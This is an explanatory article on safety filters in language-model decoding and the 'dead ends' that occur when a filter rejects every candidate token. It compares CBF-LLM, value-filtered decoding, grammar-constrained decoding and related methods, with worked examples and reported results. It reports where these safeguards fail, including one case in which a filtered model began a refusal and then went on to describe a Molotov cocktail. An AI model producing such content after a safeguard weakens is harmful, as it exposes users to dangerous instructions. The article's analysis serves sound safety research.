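# Dead ends in filtered text generation: what to do when every candidate continuation is rejected

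## What is a dead end in filtered text generation?

Filtered text generation controls what a language model writes without changing the model. A second program, the filter, checks each small piece of text before it is added to the output. Developers use filters to keep out abuse or dangerous instructions, and also for simpler purposes, such as making sure that the output is a well-formed number. The main alternative is to train the model itself to meet their requirements, which is expensive and has to be repeated when those requirements change. Developers can add a filter to a finished model and later remove it.

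A filter can reject a model's candidate continuations but cannot generate its own. Sometimes it rejects every candidate, and the text stops mid-sentence with no permitted next word. This is a dead end, and the system needs another rule to get out of it.

### How a filter acts on a model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it takes as input the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. A selection rule then picks a token, often by a random draw according to these probabilities. The system appends that token to the prefix and repeats the process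 until the model generates a special end-of-text token. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and two common ways of narrowing the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, so a language model without filters always has a possible continuation. Dead ends occur when the filters that developers add reject every candidate.

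A filter accepts or rejects each candidate token, given the prefix. The system then sets the probability of every rejected token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter rejects the first. The other two sum to 0.5, so they become 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling, in the same ratio as before. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that, of all the distributions that avoid the rejected tokens at a single step, the rescaled one is the closest to the model's own by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

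### A worked filter: CBF-LLM

The CBF-LLM system is a good example because its rule fits on one line. The idea comes from control engineering, where a "control barrier function" keeps a vehicle clear of obstacles while overriding the driver as little as possible. In CBF-LLM, the growing text corresponds to the vehicle and undesirable text to the obstacles.

The rule uses a function h that gives each text a number, which is zero or above if the text is desirable and negative if it is not. In the experiments, "desirable" meant positive in tone. Miyaoka and Inoue built h from a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, a small language model that gives a text separate scores for negative, neutral and positive. They defined h as the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so a text that scores 0.7 positive, 0.2 neutral and 0.1 negative has h = 0.5.

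Write x for the prefix and t for a candidate token. The token passes if

h(x plus t) ≥ γ · h(x)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Take the prefix with h = 0.5. At γ = 0 the filter accepts any token that keeps h from going negative. At γ = 0.8 the new value must be at least 0.4, and at γ = 1 it may not fall at all. So a token can fail even though the text would still count as desirable with it. Miyaoka and Inoue want this, since it catches words that lend the conversation "a dubious tone" before anything undesirable is on the page.

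The algorithm then runs as follows at each step.

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most to the least probable token.
2. Take the next token on the list, attach it provisionally to the prefix and compute h for the result.
3. If the token passes, put it in the allowed set with the probability the model gave it.
4. Go back to 2 until the allowed set holds K tokens.
5. Divide the probabilities in the allowed set by their sum, and draw the next token from it.

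A filter's candidate pool is the set of tokens it examines at a step. CBF-LLM searches down the list of tokens until it finds K that pass, so its pool size varies. A simpler design fixes the pool size in advance at a few dozen tokens out of the whole vocabulary.

### Where the procedure breaks

At a dead end, no token passes, and the procedure as written fails at step 4 because the loop keeps searching for K tokens that do not exist. The same failure occurs whenever fewer than K tokens pass. If K is 30 and only 29 tokens in the entire vocabulary pass, the search runs past the end of the list. A programmer would presumably add a line that stops the search there. That fixes the case of 29 tokens, but when no token passes, the sum in step 5 is still zero and the rescaling divides zero by zero.

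Miyaoka and Inoue had already set out the same loop and the same division in *CBF-LLM* (2024), but neither paper provides a fallback for when the filter rejects every candidate. In the earlier paper, they consider halting generation as soon as the text turns undesirable, but reject this as so strong an intervention that it wastes the underlying model's abilities. In the later one, they call it "mathematically severe" to require that the chosen token satisfy the rule with probability one, and suggest lowering the requirement to some smaller probability δ. That would soften the filter at ordinary steps, but it wouldn't help at a dead end. If no token passes, the chance of drawing a passing token is zero under any distribution, so the requirement fails for every δ above zero, and setting δ to zero amounts to switching the filter off.

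The gap also affects the safety guarantee. In control engineering, h is a control barrier function only if some action satisfying the constraint exists, and the guarantee depends on that. For a car, this is often easy to believe, since a car can brake. Miyaoka and Inoue do not show it for their sentiment classifier, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because h is whatever a neural network computes. The nearest thing to a brake in text generation is the end-of-text token, but the rule treats it like any other token, so whether it passes depends on the score the classifier gives the resulting text.

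In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use the same zeroing and rescaling with a different test, and they state the assumption explicitly. Their filter estimates the value function, which is the probability that the finished text will be safe if the unfiltered model continues from a given prefix, and rejects any token that takes this probability below a threshold c. Their formula requires the passing tokens to have a total probability above zero, and they assume that this holds at every prefix the filtered model can reach. They call the assumption mild when c is not too large relative to the values. That seems fair, but a developer who is worried about safety will want to raise c, which makes the assumption less mild.

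A third way is to build the failure into the definitions. *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models* (Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco, 2026) treats a constrained model as a function that is undefined at prefixes where the weights left after filtering are all zero. Generation returns an error when it reaches such a prefix. This makes it possible to compute the probability of ending in an error, which is large in a very simple case described below.

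### How the number of rejections grows

The CBF-LLM experiments give some idea of how a filter approaches this condition. To test the version that checks one token at a time, Miyaoka and Inoue had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, continue the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts. They chose posts for which h was positive for the five tokens but negative for the text Llama 3 produced from them without a filter, so that the filter would have to intervene. K was 30, and each generation ran to at most 30 new tokens. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then graded the results for naturalness and positiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

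| γ | Rejected tokens per generation | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0.0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1.0 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The number of rejections varies without a very clear trend up to γ = 0.8. In the 2024 experiment, the mildest setting also did not give the fewest, with 210 rejections at γ = 0, 138 at γ = 0.2 and 162 at γ = 0.7. Between γ = 0.8 and 1.0, the number rises eighteenfold, from an average of about 19 rejections per step to about 350 over the 30 steps. The loop collects 30 passing tokens at each step, so roughly three in five of the tokens it examined passed at γ = 0.8, and about one in thirteen at γ = 1.0.

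Miyaoka and Inoue attribute the jump to the strictness of the constraint, which few word sequences satisfy. At γ = 1, each accepted token sets a new minimum for h. Since h cannot exceed 1, the range of allowed values shrinks as the text gets more cheerful. In their sample, the opening "I agree with you on" ends up in a string of hashtags, "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa", the kind of text that can still pass when no token may lower h.

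They conclude from this sample that a high γ can make the text unnatural. The sample is certainly odd, but the grades give the claim little support, because naturalness hardly changes between γ = 0.8 and γ = 1.0 (0.327 to 0.324). Over the same range, positiveness rises sharply and the time per token nearly quadruples.

Miyaoka and Inoue report no generation that failed to finish, so the elastic pool apparently reached its 30 tokens every time. A fixed pool would have been more likely to hit a dead end. If one token in thirteen passes and the passing tokens are spread evenly along the list, a filter that examined only the 50 most probable tokens would find an average of about four acceptable ones per step, and some steps could easily have none.

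### Three causes of a dead end

When the allowed set is empty, the cause may be the text so far, the size of the candidate pool or the filter.

The text causes the dead end when the prefix is unrecoverable, meaning that it has no acceptable completion. How common this is depends on what "acceptable" means. If the standard forbids certain content, such as working instructions for a weapon, a prefix containing that content is unrecoverable because later text can't remove it. Almost any opening can still lead to an acceptable text if the standard concerns overall tone, as in Miyaoka and Inoue's example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" A prefix can also be unrecoverable for some time before anyone notices, because the filter may keep accepting tokens even though every continuation will eventually be rejected.

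Dead ends can be ruled out for formal languages. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that every prefix its grammar checker allows can be continued to a complete accepted text. This is possible because a grammar defines exactly which texts are complete and correct, but no comparable definition exists for harmless prose.

Even with a perfect grammar, generation can reach a dead end because the pool of candidate tokens is too small. Iturbide and colleagues asked GPT-2, a small, early language model, for a number between 0 and 1, and permitted only the format "0." followed by digits. At each step they kept GPT-2's 200 most probable tokens and then removed those that broke the format. Generation hit a dead end with probability about 0.434. One prefix that led to a dead end was "0.7". It was already a valid number, and adding any digit would have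 produced another, but neither a digit nor the end marker was among the 200 tokens.

The remaining possibility is that the pool contained acceptable tokens and the filter misjudged them. Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge this risk in their own system, CBF-LLM, which applies a RoBERTa classifier to fragments although it was trained on whole texts. The classifier may classify "It is a nice day." correctly and still be unreliable on "It is a". Such a filter will reject some text that would have turned out safe, which is a false alarm, and enough false alarms at one step turn a good prefix into a dead end. Miyaoka and Inoue also offer a variant that tests several tokens at a time, because some sentences begin badly and end well. The opposite error is a miss, in which the filter accepts unsafe text. A miss doesn't interrupt generation immediately, but it can lead to an unrecoverable prefix, so a dead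 end may result from a mistake many tokens earlier.

These cases look identical when the failure occurs, because the system has only an empty set of candidates. Enlarging the pool is an easy test. If a token further down the list passes, the pool was too small. If the whole vocabulary fails, either the prefix is unrecoverable or the filter is wrong. The filter's own output cannot settle which, so this requires a separate check by a person or a guard model, which is a classifier that judges whether finished or partial text is unsafe.

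### A nine-string example

Real vocabularies are too large for anyone to follow every route through them, so it helps to have a case small enough to work out by hand. Let a text consist of exactly two symbols, each of which the model draws uniformly from A, B and C. There are nine possible texts, all equally likely without a filter:

AA, AB, AC, BA, BB, BC, CA, CB, CC.

The filter accepts A, B or C as the first symbol. After A, it rejects all three symbols. After B, it rejects B and C but accepts A. After C, it accepts all three. The acceptable texts are therefore BA, CA, CB and CC.

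The prefix A is unrecoverable, but the filter accepts it because it doesn't check what can follow a single symbol. The prefix B is recoverable, but if the candidate pool held only two symbols and these were B and C, the system would report a dead end even though BA was available. If a faulty filter rejected everything after C, the system would reach a dead end there even though every continuation of C is acceptable. The example has only nine texts, four of them good, so we can also calculate exactly how often a given method of handling dead ends produces each good text.

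### What a system can do

The system can accept the least bad token. Einbinder and colleagues do this when every candidate drawn falls below the threshold, taking the one with the highest estimated value. The system can also backtrack, deleting the most recent tokens and generating again from an earlier place in the text, called the rollback point. Iturbide and colleagues go back one token and bar the token that led to the dead end. Developers can also train the model to emit a reset token, which signals the system to discard the draft, so that the model itself triggers the restart. Or the system can stop and show the user a fixed refusal.

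## Why do filters lead a model into dead ends, and can they be avoided in advance?

In the nine-string example, the mistake comes one step before the dead end, when the filter accepts A. A filter that checked the second step in advance would have rejected A and left the model to choose between B and C, both of which have acceptable endings.

A filter can test whether the text is acceptable with the candidate token added, or whether it can still end acceptably. CBF-LLM uses the first kind of test, since its function h scores the prefix up to and including the candidate. A falling score may hint at later problems, but the definition of h doesn't include later tokens. Only a forward-looking test can detect an unrecoverable prefix before the model enters it. Process verifiers and reachability monitors are forward-looking because they check whether an acceptable or an unsafe ending is still reachable.

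A model can avoid dead ends without any foresight if no token is ever rejected outright. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw a boundary between toxic and non-toxic examples in the model's internal representation of text. They score each candidate token by its margin, the signed distance from that boundary once the token is added. They rescale the margins to lie between 0 and 1, multiply them by a strength β and add them to the model's own scores before the softmax. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities can therefore change by a factor of at most e^β. Every token keeps some probability, so generation never stalls. But the margin describes only the text so far, so the model can still reach a prefix that has no acceptable ending.

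### Why an exact value function prevents dead ends

Write V(x) for the value of prefix x, its chance of a safe ending under the unfiltered model, and p(t) for the probability that the model gives to token t after x. The model has to add some token next, so

V(x) = sum over all t of p(t) · V(x plus t).

The value of a prefix is thus the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the value a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Einbinder and colleagues use this property in their work on value-filtered decoding.

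Suppose that V(x) is at least c, and that the filter rejects any token that takes the value below c. If every token the model could add led to a value below c, their average would also be below c, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one token passes. Whichever passing token the system picks, the new prefix also has a value of at least c, so the same argument applies at every later step until the text ends. The only requirement is that the prompt has a value of at least c.

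This holds for the nine strings. The values of A, B and C are 0, 1/3 and 1, and their average is 4/9, which is the share of acceptable texts. At c = 0.3, the filter rejects A and accepts B and C. After B, it accepts only A, and the model can produce all four acceptable texts and nothing else. At c = 0.4, the filter also rejects B, so the model can no longer produce the acceptable text BA.

Raising the threshold c did not make the output safer in that example, and the same holds generally when the values are exact. A finished text has a value of either 1 or 0, so any c above zero blocks the final step into an unsafe text. A higher c only makes the filter intervene earlier and more often. Einbinder and colleagues assume that passing tokens always have a total probability above zero. With exact values, this assumption follows from the averaging property at every prefix the filtered model can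 reach, provided the prompt scores at least c.

The proof shows that a passing token exists in the vocabulary, but the token may not be in the candidate pool. Let Z be the total probability of the passing tokens. Their values are at most 1 and all the others are below c, so V(x) is at most Z + (1 − Z) · c. Rearranged, this gives

Z ≥ (V(x) − c) / (1 − c).

If the prefix has a value of 0.9 and c is 0.8, the passing tokens hold at least half of the probability, and a small pool of candidates will almost certainly contain one. If the prefix has a value of exactly 0.8, the bound drops to zero. For example, one token might have probability 0.001 and value 1, while all the others have values just under 0.8. A system that drew 50 candidates at random would miss that token about 95% of the time and report a dead end.

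### What breaks the argument

The prompt may already score below c. Suppose c is 0.8, the prompt has a value of 0.6, and every first token leaves the value at about 0.6. The filter rejects every first token, even though 60% of the model's answers would have been safe. The prefix is recoverable, and the dead end comes entirely from the threshold. Prompts that score below c are not rare. In one test by Einbinder and colleagues, on questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the unfiltered model gave harmless answers 76% of the time. Some of those prompts must therefore score 0.76 or less. A threshold of 0.8 leaves them outside the proof's guarantee, though many will avoid a dead end in practice because the opening words of a refusal lead to a prefix with a high value.

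No one has the exact values either. A developer could estimate a value by having the model finish the text many times and counting the safe results. For a value near 0.8, 400 completions give a standard error of 0.02. Doing this for 50 candidates at each of 100 steps would take two million completions for a single answer. Einbinder and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the value from the language model's internal state, and note that such an estimate may no longer be a martingale.

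The damage depends on the size of the error. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than η, and the filter's threshold is c. A prefix with an estimated value of c has a true value of at least c − η, so some extension also has a true value of at least c − η, but its estimate could be as low as c − 2η. With c = 0.8 and η = 0.03, the best candidate might score only 0.74, and the filter would reject it. Dead ends are impossible only after prefixes whose estimated value is at least c + 2η. Overestimates are more dangerous, since they can lead the model into a prefix from which it cannot recover.

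An ordinary classifier scores a text and its extensions separately, so its scores lack the averaging property. For example, a sentiment classifier can give a prefix 0.5 and its only three plausible extensions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If those scores were values, the prefix could not score more than 0.3. The CBF-LLM condition, which compares the new score with the old one, can therefore fail for every token at once, however accurate the classifier is.

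### Masking tokens that cannot be completed in time

When constraints are formal, a program can foresee dead ends exactly by computing which endings are still possible. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in existing tools for structured output. These tools reject a token only if no valid text of any length could follow it. A model writing JSON, a common data format that encloses its contents in braces, can therefore keep opening new braces until it reaches the length limit. Every token passes the filter, so the model never runs out of candidates, but the result is invalid. The prefix became unrecoverable earlier, when too few tokens remained to close all the braces.

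Their remedy, globally constrained decoding, accounts for the remaining length. It requires the constraint as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as each symbol arrives. A text is valid if it ends in one of the states marked as accepting. The algorithm works backwards from the length limit. In the nine-string example, with no symbols left to write, the automaton must already be in an accepting state. With one symbol left, a state is good if some symbol leads from it to an accepting state, which is true after B and C but not after A. The algorithm therefore removes A before the model writes anything. Dang and colleagues store the automaton as matrices of zeros and ones so that a graphics processor can check the whole vocabulary at once.

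Globally constrained decoding was tested on 1,000 function-calling tasks, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to write a correctly formatted instruction to another program within 128 tokens. All the methods ran several drafts in parallel and repeatedly replaced weak drafts with copies of strong ones. With JSON output, the existing approach satisfied the constraint 95.26% of the time with four drafts and 95.40% with sixteen. Globally constrained decoding reached 100% in both cases. It took 1.86 milliseconds per token, only slightly longer than the existing approach at 1.83. Generation with no constraint took 1.69.

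However, a valid text is not necessarily a good one. On a task of writing SQL database queries, globally constrained decoding with a single draft gave the right result 59.0% of the time, slightly less than the existing approach's 59.8%. It did better only with more drafts, reaching 69.0% against 67.2% with eight. One reason may be that the mask keeps a token if any valid completion exists, even one that the model would almost never write.

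To account for this, Dang and colleagues add a second version that estimates how likely a valid completion is. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the language model. They can then calculate the exact probability that the simpler model's text will satisfy the constraint. This value only approximates the probability for the language model, but it is still a useful guide. Using it makes generation between 3.1 and 10.2 times slower than unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

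The automaton can also be too large to build. For the SQL grammar, a token-level automaton that can occupy several states at once had 31,858 states. The computer ran out of memory while building the equivalent automaton that occupies only one state at a time.

To avoid dead ends in advance, a filter has to account for every restriction on the next token, including the size of the candidate pool. Iturbide and colleagues treat the pool as part of the constraint and remove every token that would lead immediately to a dead end. In their GPT-2 example, this rules out every digit after "0." except 1 to 5 and reduces the probability of a dead end to zero. It also prevents GPT-2 from starting on "0.7", which it could have finished with a larger pool.

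Looking one step ahead was enough in that example, but it isn't always. Suppose that the only possible continuation of "a" is "aa", and that "aa" is a dead end. Removing "aa" leaves "a" with no continuation, so "a" becomes a dead end too. The procedure therefore has to repeat until a pass changes nothing. Iturbide and colleagues prove that no pass removes a text that the constrained model could have completed, although the passes do change how probable the remaining texts are.

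None of this carries over to harmfulness, because nobody can write an automaton that recognizes harmful text. An automaton can check for a list of banned phrases, but a warning about which cleaning products not to mix can share most of its words with a recipe for a toxic gas. Whether a text is a warning or a recipe may depend on the question it answers.

### Capping the probability of risky tokens

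A model can learn foresight from examples through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In that field, "dead end" means a state that leads to a bad outcome with at least a specified probability. This is closer to an unrecoverable prefix than to an empty set of candidates. Ko and colleagues list rectification, an earlier method that applies this theory to toxic language.

Rectification assigns a reward of −1 to a text that ends up toxic and 0 to any other. Let Q(x, t) be the expected reward when the model adds token t to prefix x and then continues. A Q of −0.3 means a 30% risk of a toxic ending. Rectification caps the probability of choosing t at 1 + Q(x, t), so a token with a 30% risk can have a probability of at most 0.7, and a token that makes toxicity certain has a probability of 0.

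"Then continues" can be defined in two ways. If the later tokens are the best possible ones, Q measures only the risk that no choice can avoid, so it identifies unrecoverable prefixes. This version is hard to learn because it requires finding the lowest risk estimate among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Most of these tokens never occur in the training data, and with so many estimates, at least one will nearly always be close to zero. In practice, rectification uses the other definition and learns the risk from the tokens that actually followed. If the unfiltered model generated those tokens, 1 + Q(x, t) is V(x plus t), the value function again. The cap then limits each token's probability to the value of the prefix it leads to.

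On its own, this cap is a weak restriction. A token with a probability of 0.05 and a 90% risk has a cap of 0.1, so the rule doesn't change it. Since most tokens in a large vocabulary are improbable, the cap mainly affects the few likely ones. Rectification therefore also removes any token for which 1 + Q is below a threshold ε. This makes the method stronger but brings back the original problem, because a high enough ε removes every token. Even without the threshold, the caps can be impossible to satisfy, because the probabilities at each step must add up to 1 and the caps may add up to less.

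In tests with GPT-2 XL on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, rectification at ε = 0.3 reduced the share of continuations that an automated rater classed as toxic from 61.1% without filtering to 10.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.5 to 21.6, so the model's general ability declined somewhat. The method also requires a second model, trained on several hundred thousand sample texts, to estimate the risk, although one such model can serve several language models that share a vocabulary.

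The results for threats show why learned foresight offers no full guarantee. At the same setting, the share of threats fell only by about half, from 16.2% to 8.3%, while the share of toxic texts overall fell by more than four fifths. This is probably because threats made up just 0.3% of the comments used to train the toxicity classifier, which supplied the rewards. The risk estimate can only cover the kinds of harm that the classifier recognises, and a developer may not know which kinds are missing.

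### Proving that a permitted action always exists

Control theorists have tried to prove that the set of permitted actions is never empty. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, do this by moving the control inside the language model. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, that changes from layer to layer. The final vector of the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. Silvestre and colleagues treat the passage through the layers as continuous time and assume that a controller can steer the first token's vector during it. They ask whether this steering can keep the last token's vector in a region that a classifier scores as non-toxic.

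Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, extend this work so that the vector also keeps a fixed distance from the edge of the region. In both papers, the safety condition on the controller's adjustment u has the form

a + b · u ≥ d

where a is the effect of the model's own dynamics, b is the controller's influence and d is the required level. If b is not zero, some u always satisfies the condition. In one dimension, u = (d − a)/b will do. This is essentially the whole proof that the permitted set is non-empty, and it shows why the result does not transfer to an ordinary filter. A controller can make u as large as it needs to be, whereas a filter has to choose from a fixed list of tokens.

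The guarantee requires the influence b to be nonzero. For this, steering the first token must be able to move the last one in every direction, and the classifier's score must have a slope at the current point. Silvestre and colleagues prove that the steering condition holds for almost every choice of the model's attention parameters. But Singh and colleagues point out that this result covers one state at a time, so a developer would have to check the condition for the actual model throughout the region where it operates. The slope condition always fails somewhere, because the score has a maximum and a minimum and is flat at both, so the guarantee applies only while the vector stays away from such points.

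As the influence approaches zero, the required adjustment grows without limit. With a = −1 and d = 1, an influence of 0.5 requires an adjustment of 4, and an influence of 0.01 requires 200. The proof assumes that the controller can make adjustments of any size, that adjustment is continuous, and that the classifier is smooth, which many real classifiers are not.

The score must also start outside the safety margin, and if it starts close to the margin, it must already be improving fast enough. Singh and colleagues' guarantee does not cover prompts that fail this test, much as the averaging proof does not cover prompts that score below c. The condition presumably has to hold again after each new token, since every token starts a new pass through the model. If so, a text could still reach a dead end between two passes.

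Their simulation is very small, with a single attention head and two tokens whose vectors move on a circle. They ran 150 trials and compared their controller with the earlier design, which has no margin. Neither crossed the toxicity limit. The median closest approach to the limit was 0.340 with the new controller and 0.080 with the old one, so the margin worked as intended. But the new controller's average effort was 24.2, about 56 times the old one's 0.43. It also violated its margin of 0.1 in 1.3% of the trials, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation adjusts the controller at intervals, while the proof requires continuous adjustment.

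They make no claim about deployed language models. Their mathematical model leaves out the random draw of the next token, so an unlucky choice could follow even a vector in the safe region. For classifiers that are not smooth, they suggest using a smooth approximation and show that if the two never differ by more than a known amount, the real classifier keeps the margin minus that amount. A developer could in principle establish such a bound because a computer can evaluate both classifiers, but no one can establish one for the difference between the classifier's score and actual harm.

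## What happens if the filter accepts the least bad token?

There is no proof that an ordinary filter will find a passing token at every step, so a developer has to decide in advance what the system does when every token fails. The simplest choice is to take the rejected token that came closest to passing and continue from there. This takes almost no extra computation, since the filter has already scored the candidates, and the user sees no interruption.

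### The fallback in value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues' method, value-filtered decoding, rejects any token whose estimated value is below c. If it rejects every candidate, it accepts the least bad one.

1. Draw one token from the model's own distribution and estimate the value of the prefix with that token added.
2. If the estimate is at least c, add the token to the text.
3. Otherwise, draw up to K − 1 more tokens and add the first one that reaches c.
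4. If all K fail, add the one with the highest estimate.

The candidate pool here is a random sample with repeats, so a token with a probability of 0.9 fills about 36 of the 40 places. Tokens accepted in step 2 or 3, unlike those accepted in step 4, follow exactly the distribution that zeroing and rescaling would give, and the system doesn't have to score the whole vocabulary to get it.

*Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with a different fallback. The filter, called MARA, goes through a short list of candidates from the most to the least probable, and if it rejects all the others, it accepts the last one. That token is the least probable on the list, and there is no reason to expect it to be the safest. Zhang and colleagues defend the rule as a balance between quality and diversity. But their network computes a probability of acceptance for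 each candidate, so MARA could presumably rank the candidates by that probability instead.

If the filter's values are exact, choosing only tokens that pass keeps the probability of a safe ending at c or above. This guarantee assumes that an acceptable token always exists, so it doesn't cover a step where the filter accepts the least bad token, or the steps after it until the value is back above c.

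Accepting the least bad token may well bring the text back to the threshold. A prefix's value is the average of its extensions' values, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the best extension is never worse than the prefix. Suppose the threshold c is 0.8 and the prefix has a value of 0.6, with half of the model's probability on tokens that lead to 0.7 and half on tokens that lead to 0.5. No token passes, but ten draws will almost certainly include one that leads to 0.7, and the fallback accepts it. If the next tokens lead to 0.8 or 0.6, the filter can accept one that returns the text to the threshold.

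Accepting the least bad token only works if the text can still be recovered. After an unrecoverable prefix, every extension has a value of zero, so the choice among them is arbitrary. In the nine-string example, this happens after A, which the filter lets the model write one time in three. A real estimator would give the three continuations slightly different scores, so its errors would determine which one is chosen.

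### How often the fallback fires

Einbinder and colleagues set c indirectly, through α, the share of answers that the filter may disturb even though they would have been safe anyway. A higher α gives a higher c. They counted fallbacks for five settings of α and four of K, on prompts from three public datasets. These are the results for HH-RLHF, where 84% of the unfiltered model's answers were harmless. The harmlessness column gives the range over the four values of K.

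| α | Fallback rate, K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 | K = 80 | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 82.0–83.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 89.5–91.5% |
| 0.45 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 92.5–94.0% |
| 0.65 | 8.5% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 94.0–96.5% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 69.5% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 93.5–96.0% |

On the other two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, the rate stayed below 10% at every setting.

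Einbinder and colleagues do not state whether the rate counts tokens or answers, but it is almost certainly the share of answers with at least one fallback. Every rate is a multiple of 1/200, and the standard error at 70% is 3.2 percentage points, which is what 200 yes-or-no observations would give. The share of tokens is much lower. If answers were 200 tokens long and fallbacks occurred independently, 70% of answers would correspond to only 0.6% of tokens. The true share of tokens could be higher, because fallbacks probably occur in runs.

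The rate hardly changes with K, which is a clue to the cause. Let Z again be the total probability of the acceptable tokens at a step. One draw misses them with probability 1 − Z, so all K draws miss them with probability

(1 − Z)^K.

With Z = 0.05, this chance is 60% at K = 10, 36% at K = 20, 13% at K = 40 and under 2% at K = 80. If most dead ends happened at steps like that, the fallback rate would have fallen sharply as K grew. With Z = 0.001, the chance only falls from 99% to 92% over the same range. The flat rates therefore suggest that acceptable tokens have almost no probability at a typical dead end. The small pool isn't the main cause, which leaves the prefix or the filter. With 200 answers per setting, the experiment could miss a modest effect of K, but not one as large as Z = 0.05 implies.

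The acceptable tokens may vanish together because of how the estimator is trained. Einbinder and colleagues add a training penalty for differences between the scores of neighbouring positions in a text. This keeps the estimate from jumping, but it also makes most candidates score close to the current prefix and therefore close to each other. When the score drifts down to c, nearly all of them fail at the same step. If the prompt already scores well below c, nearly all of them would fail at the first token.

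At α = 0.85, the cause is probably the threshold, which is set so high that about 85% of safe answers fall below it at some point. Einbinder and colleagues advise against this setting because it does little to preserve the model's own behaviour. They don't explain why the fallback rate jumps only on HH-RLHF. The calibrated threshold on that dataset may have landed just above the scores that the estimator gives to ordinary prefixes.

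A larger K doesn't prevent these dead ends, so it's a poor use of computing time. On HH-RLHF at α = 0.85, raising K from 10 to 80 candidates slowed generation from 48.8 to 40.0 tokens per second, with no discernible gain in harmlessness or helpfulness.

### Are the resulting answers safe?

At α = 0.85, most answers contained a fallback, meaning a token that the filter had rejected, yet about 95% of all answers were harmless. At K = 40, 68% of answers contained a fallback and 4% were unsafe. Even if every unsafe answer contained a fallback, 94% of the answers with one would still be harmless. This is plausible because a token can miss a very high threshold and still lead to a prefix that is very likely to end safely.

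The same calculation doesn't show that fallbacks are safe at lower settings. At α = 0.45 and K = 40, 9 of the 200 answers contained a fallback and 13 were unsafe, so all 9 could be among the 13. The overall harmlessness figures therefore can't show whether a rare fallback is dangerous. A developer would need the unsafe rate among only the answers that contain a fallback.

The harmlessness figures also have weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers and had also produced the labels for training the value estimator, so the filter was trained to match the judgments of the model that evaluated it. The judge agreed with the researchers on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%), and an 8.6% error rate matters when settings differ by only a few points.

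The model card *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, by HenDav, reports a weaker result from a larger test. It covers a released version of the estimator for Mistral 7B, an open model. On 2,178 unseen HH-RLHF prompts with K = 8, filtering reduced the share of unsafe answers from 46.2% to 35.9%, but a separate helpfulness score fell from 0.532 to 0.466. The card measures risk rather than safety, so its recommended threshold of 0.3 corresponds to c = 0.7. With c at 0.3 or below, the filter performed the same as the unfiltered model or slightly worse. That can't happen on average with exact values, so the estimator's errors must matter in practice.

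Einbinder and colleagues give examples of this failure. In one, the unfiltered model declined to help when asked about Molotov cocktails. The filtered model began the same refusal but chose a different word partway through and went on to describe a Molotov cocktail.

### Reweighting tokens instead of rejecting them

Soft filters, such as the method of Ko and colleagues, never end up with an empty set of candidates because they only reweight tokens. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, in which the new probability of token t is proportional to

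p(t) · exp(w · r(x plus t))

where r is the score of the prefix with t added and w sets the strength. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a scorer for unfinished text in this role, so that the model becomes less likely to choose tokens that may lead to a bad outcome.

Suppose a token with a value of 0 has probability 0.9 and a token with a value of 1 has probability 0.1. With w = 2, the bad token's probability falls only to 0.55, and with w = 10, it falls to 0.0004. A hard filter with exact values would remove the bad token at any c above zero.

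When every candidate at a prefix has the same low value, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the model samples its next token as if there were no filter. A soft filter therefore doesn't solve the problem that causes a dead end in a hard filter. It accepts the bad token without signaling a failure, whereas a hard filter detects the failure and can trigger another response.

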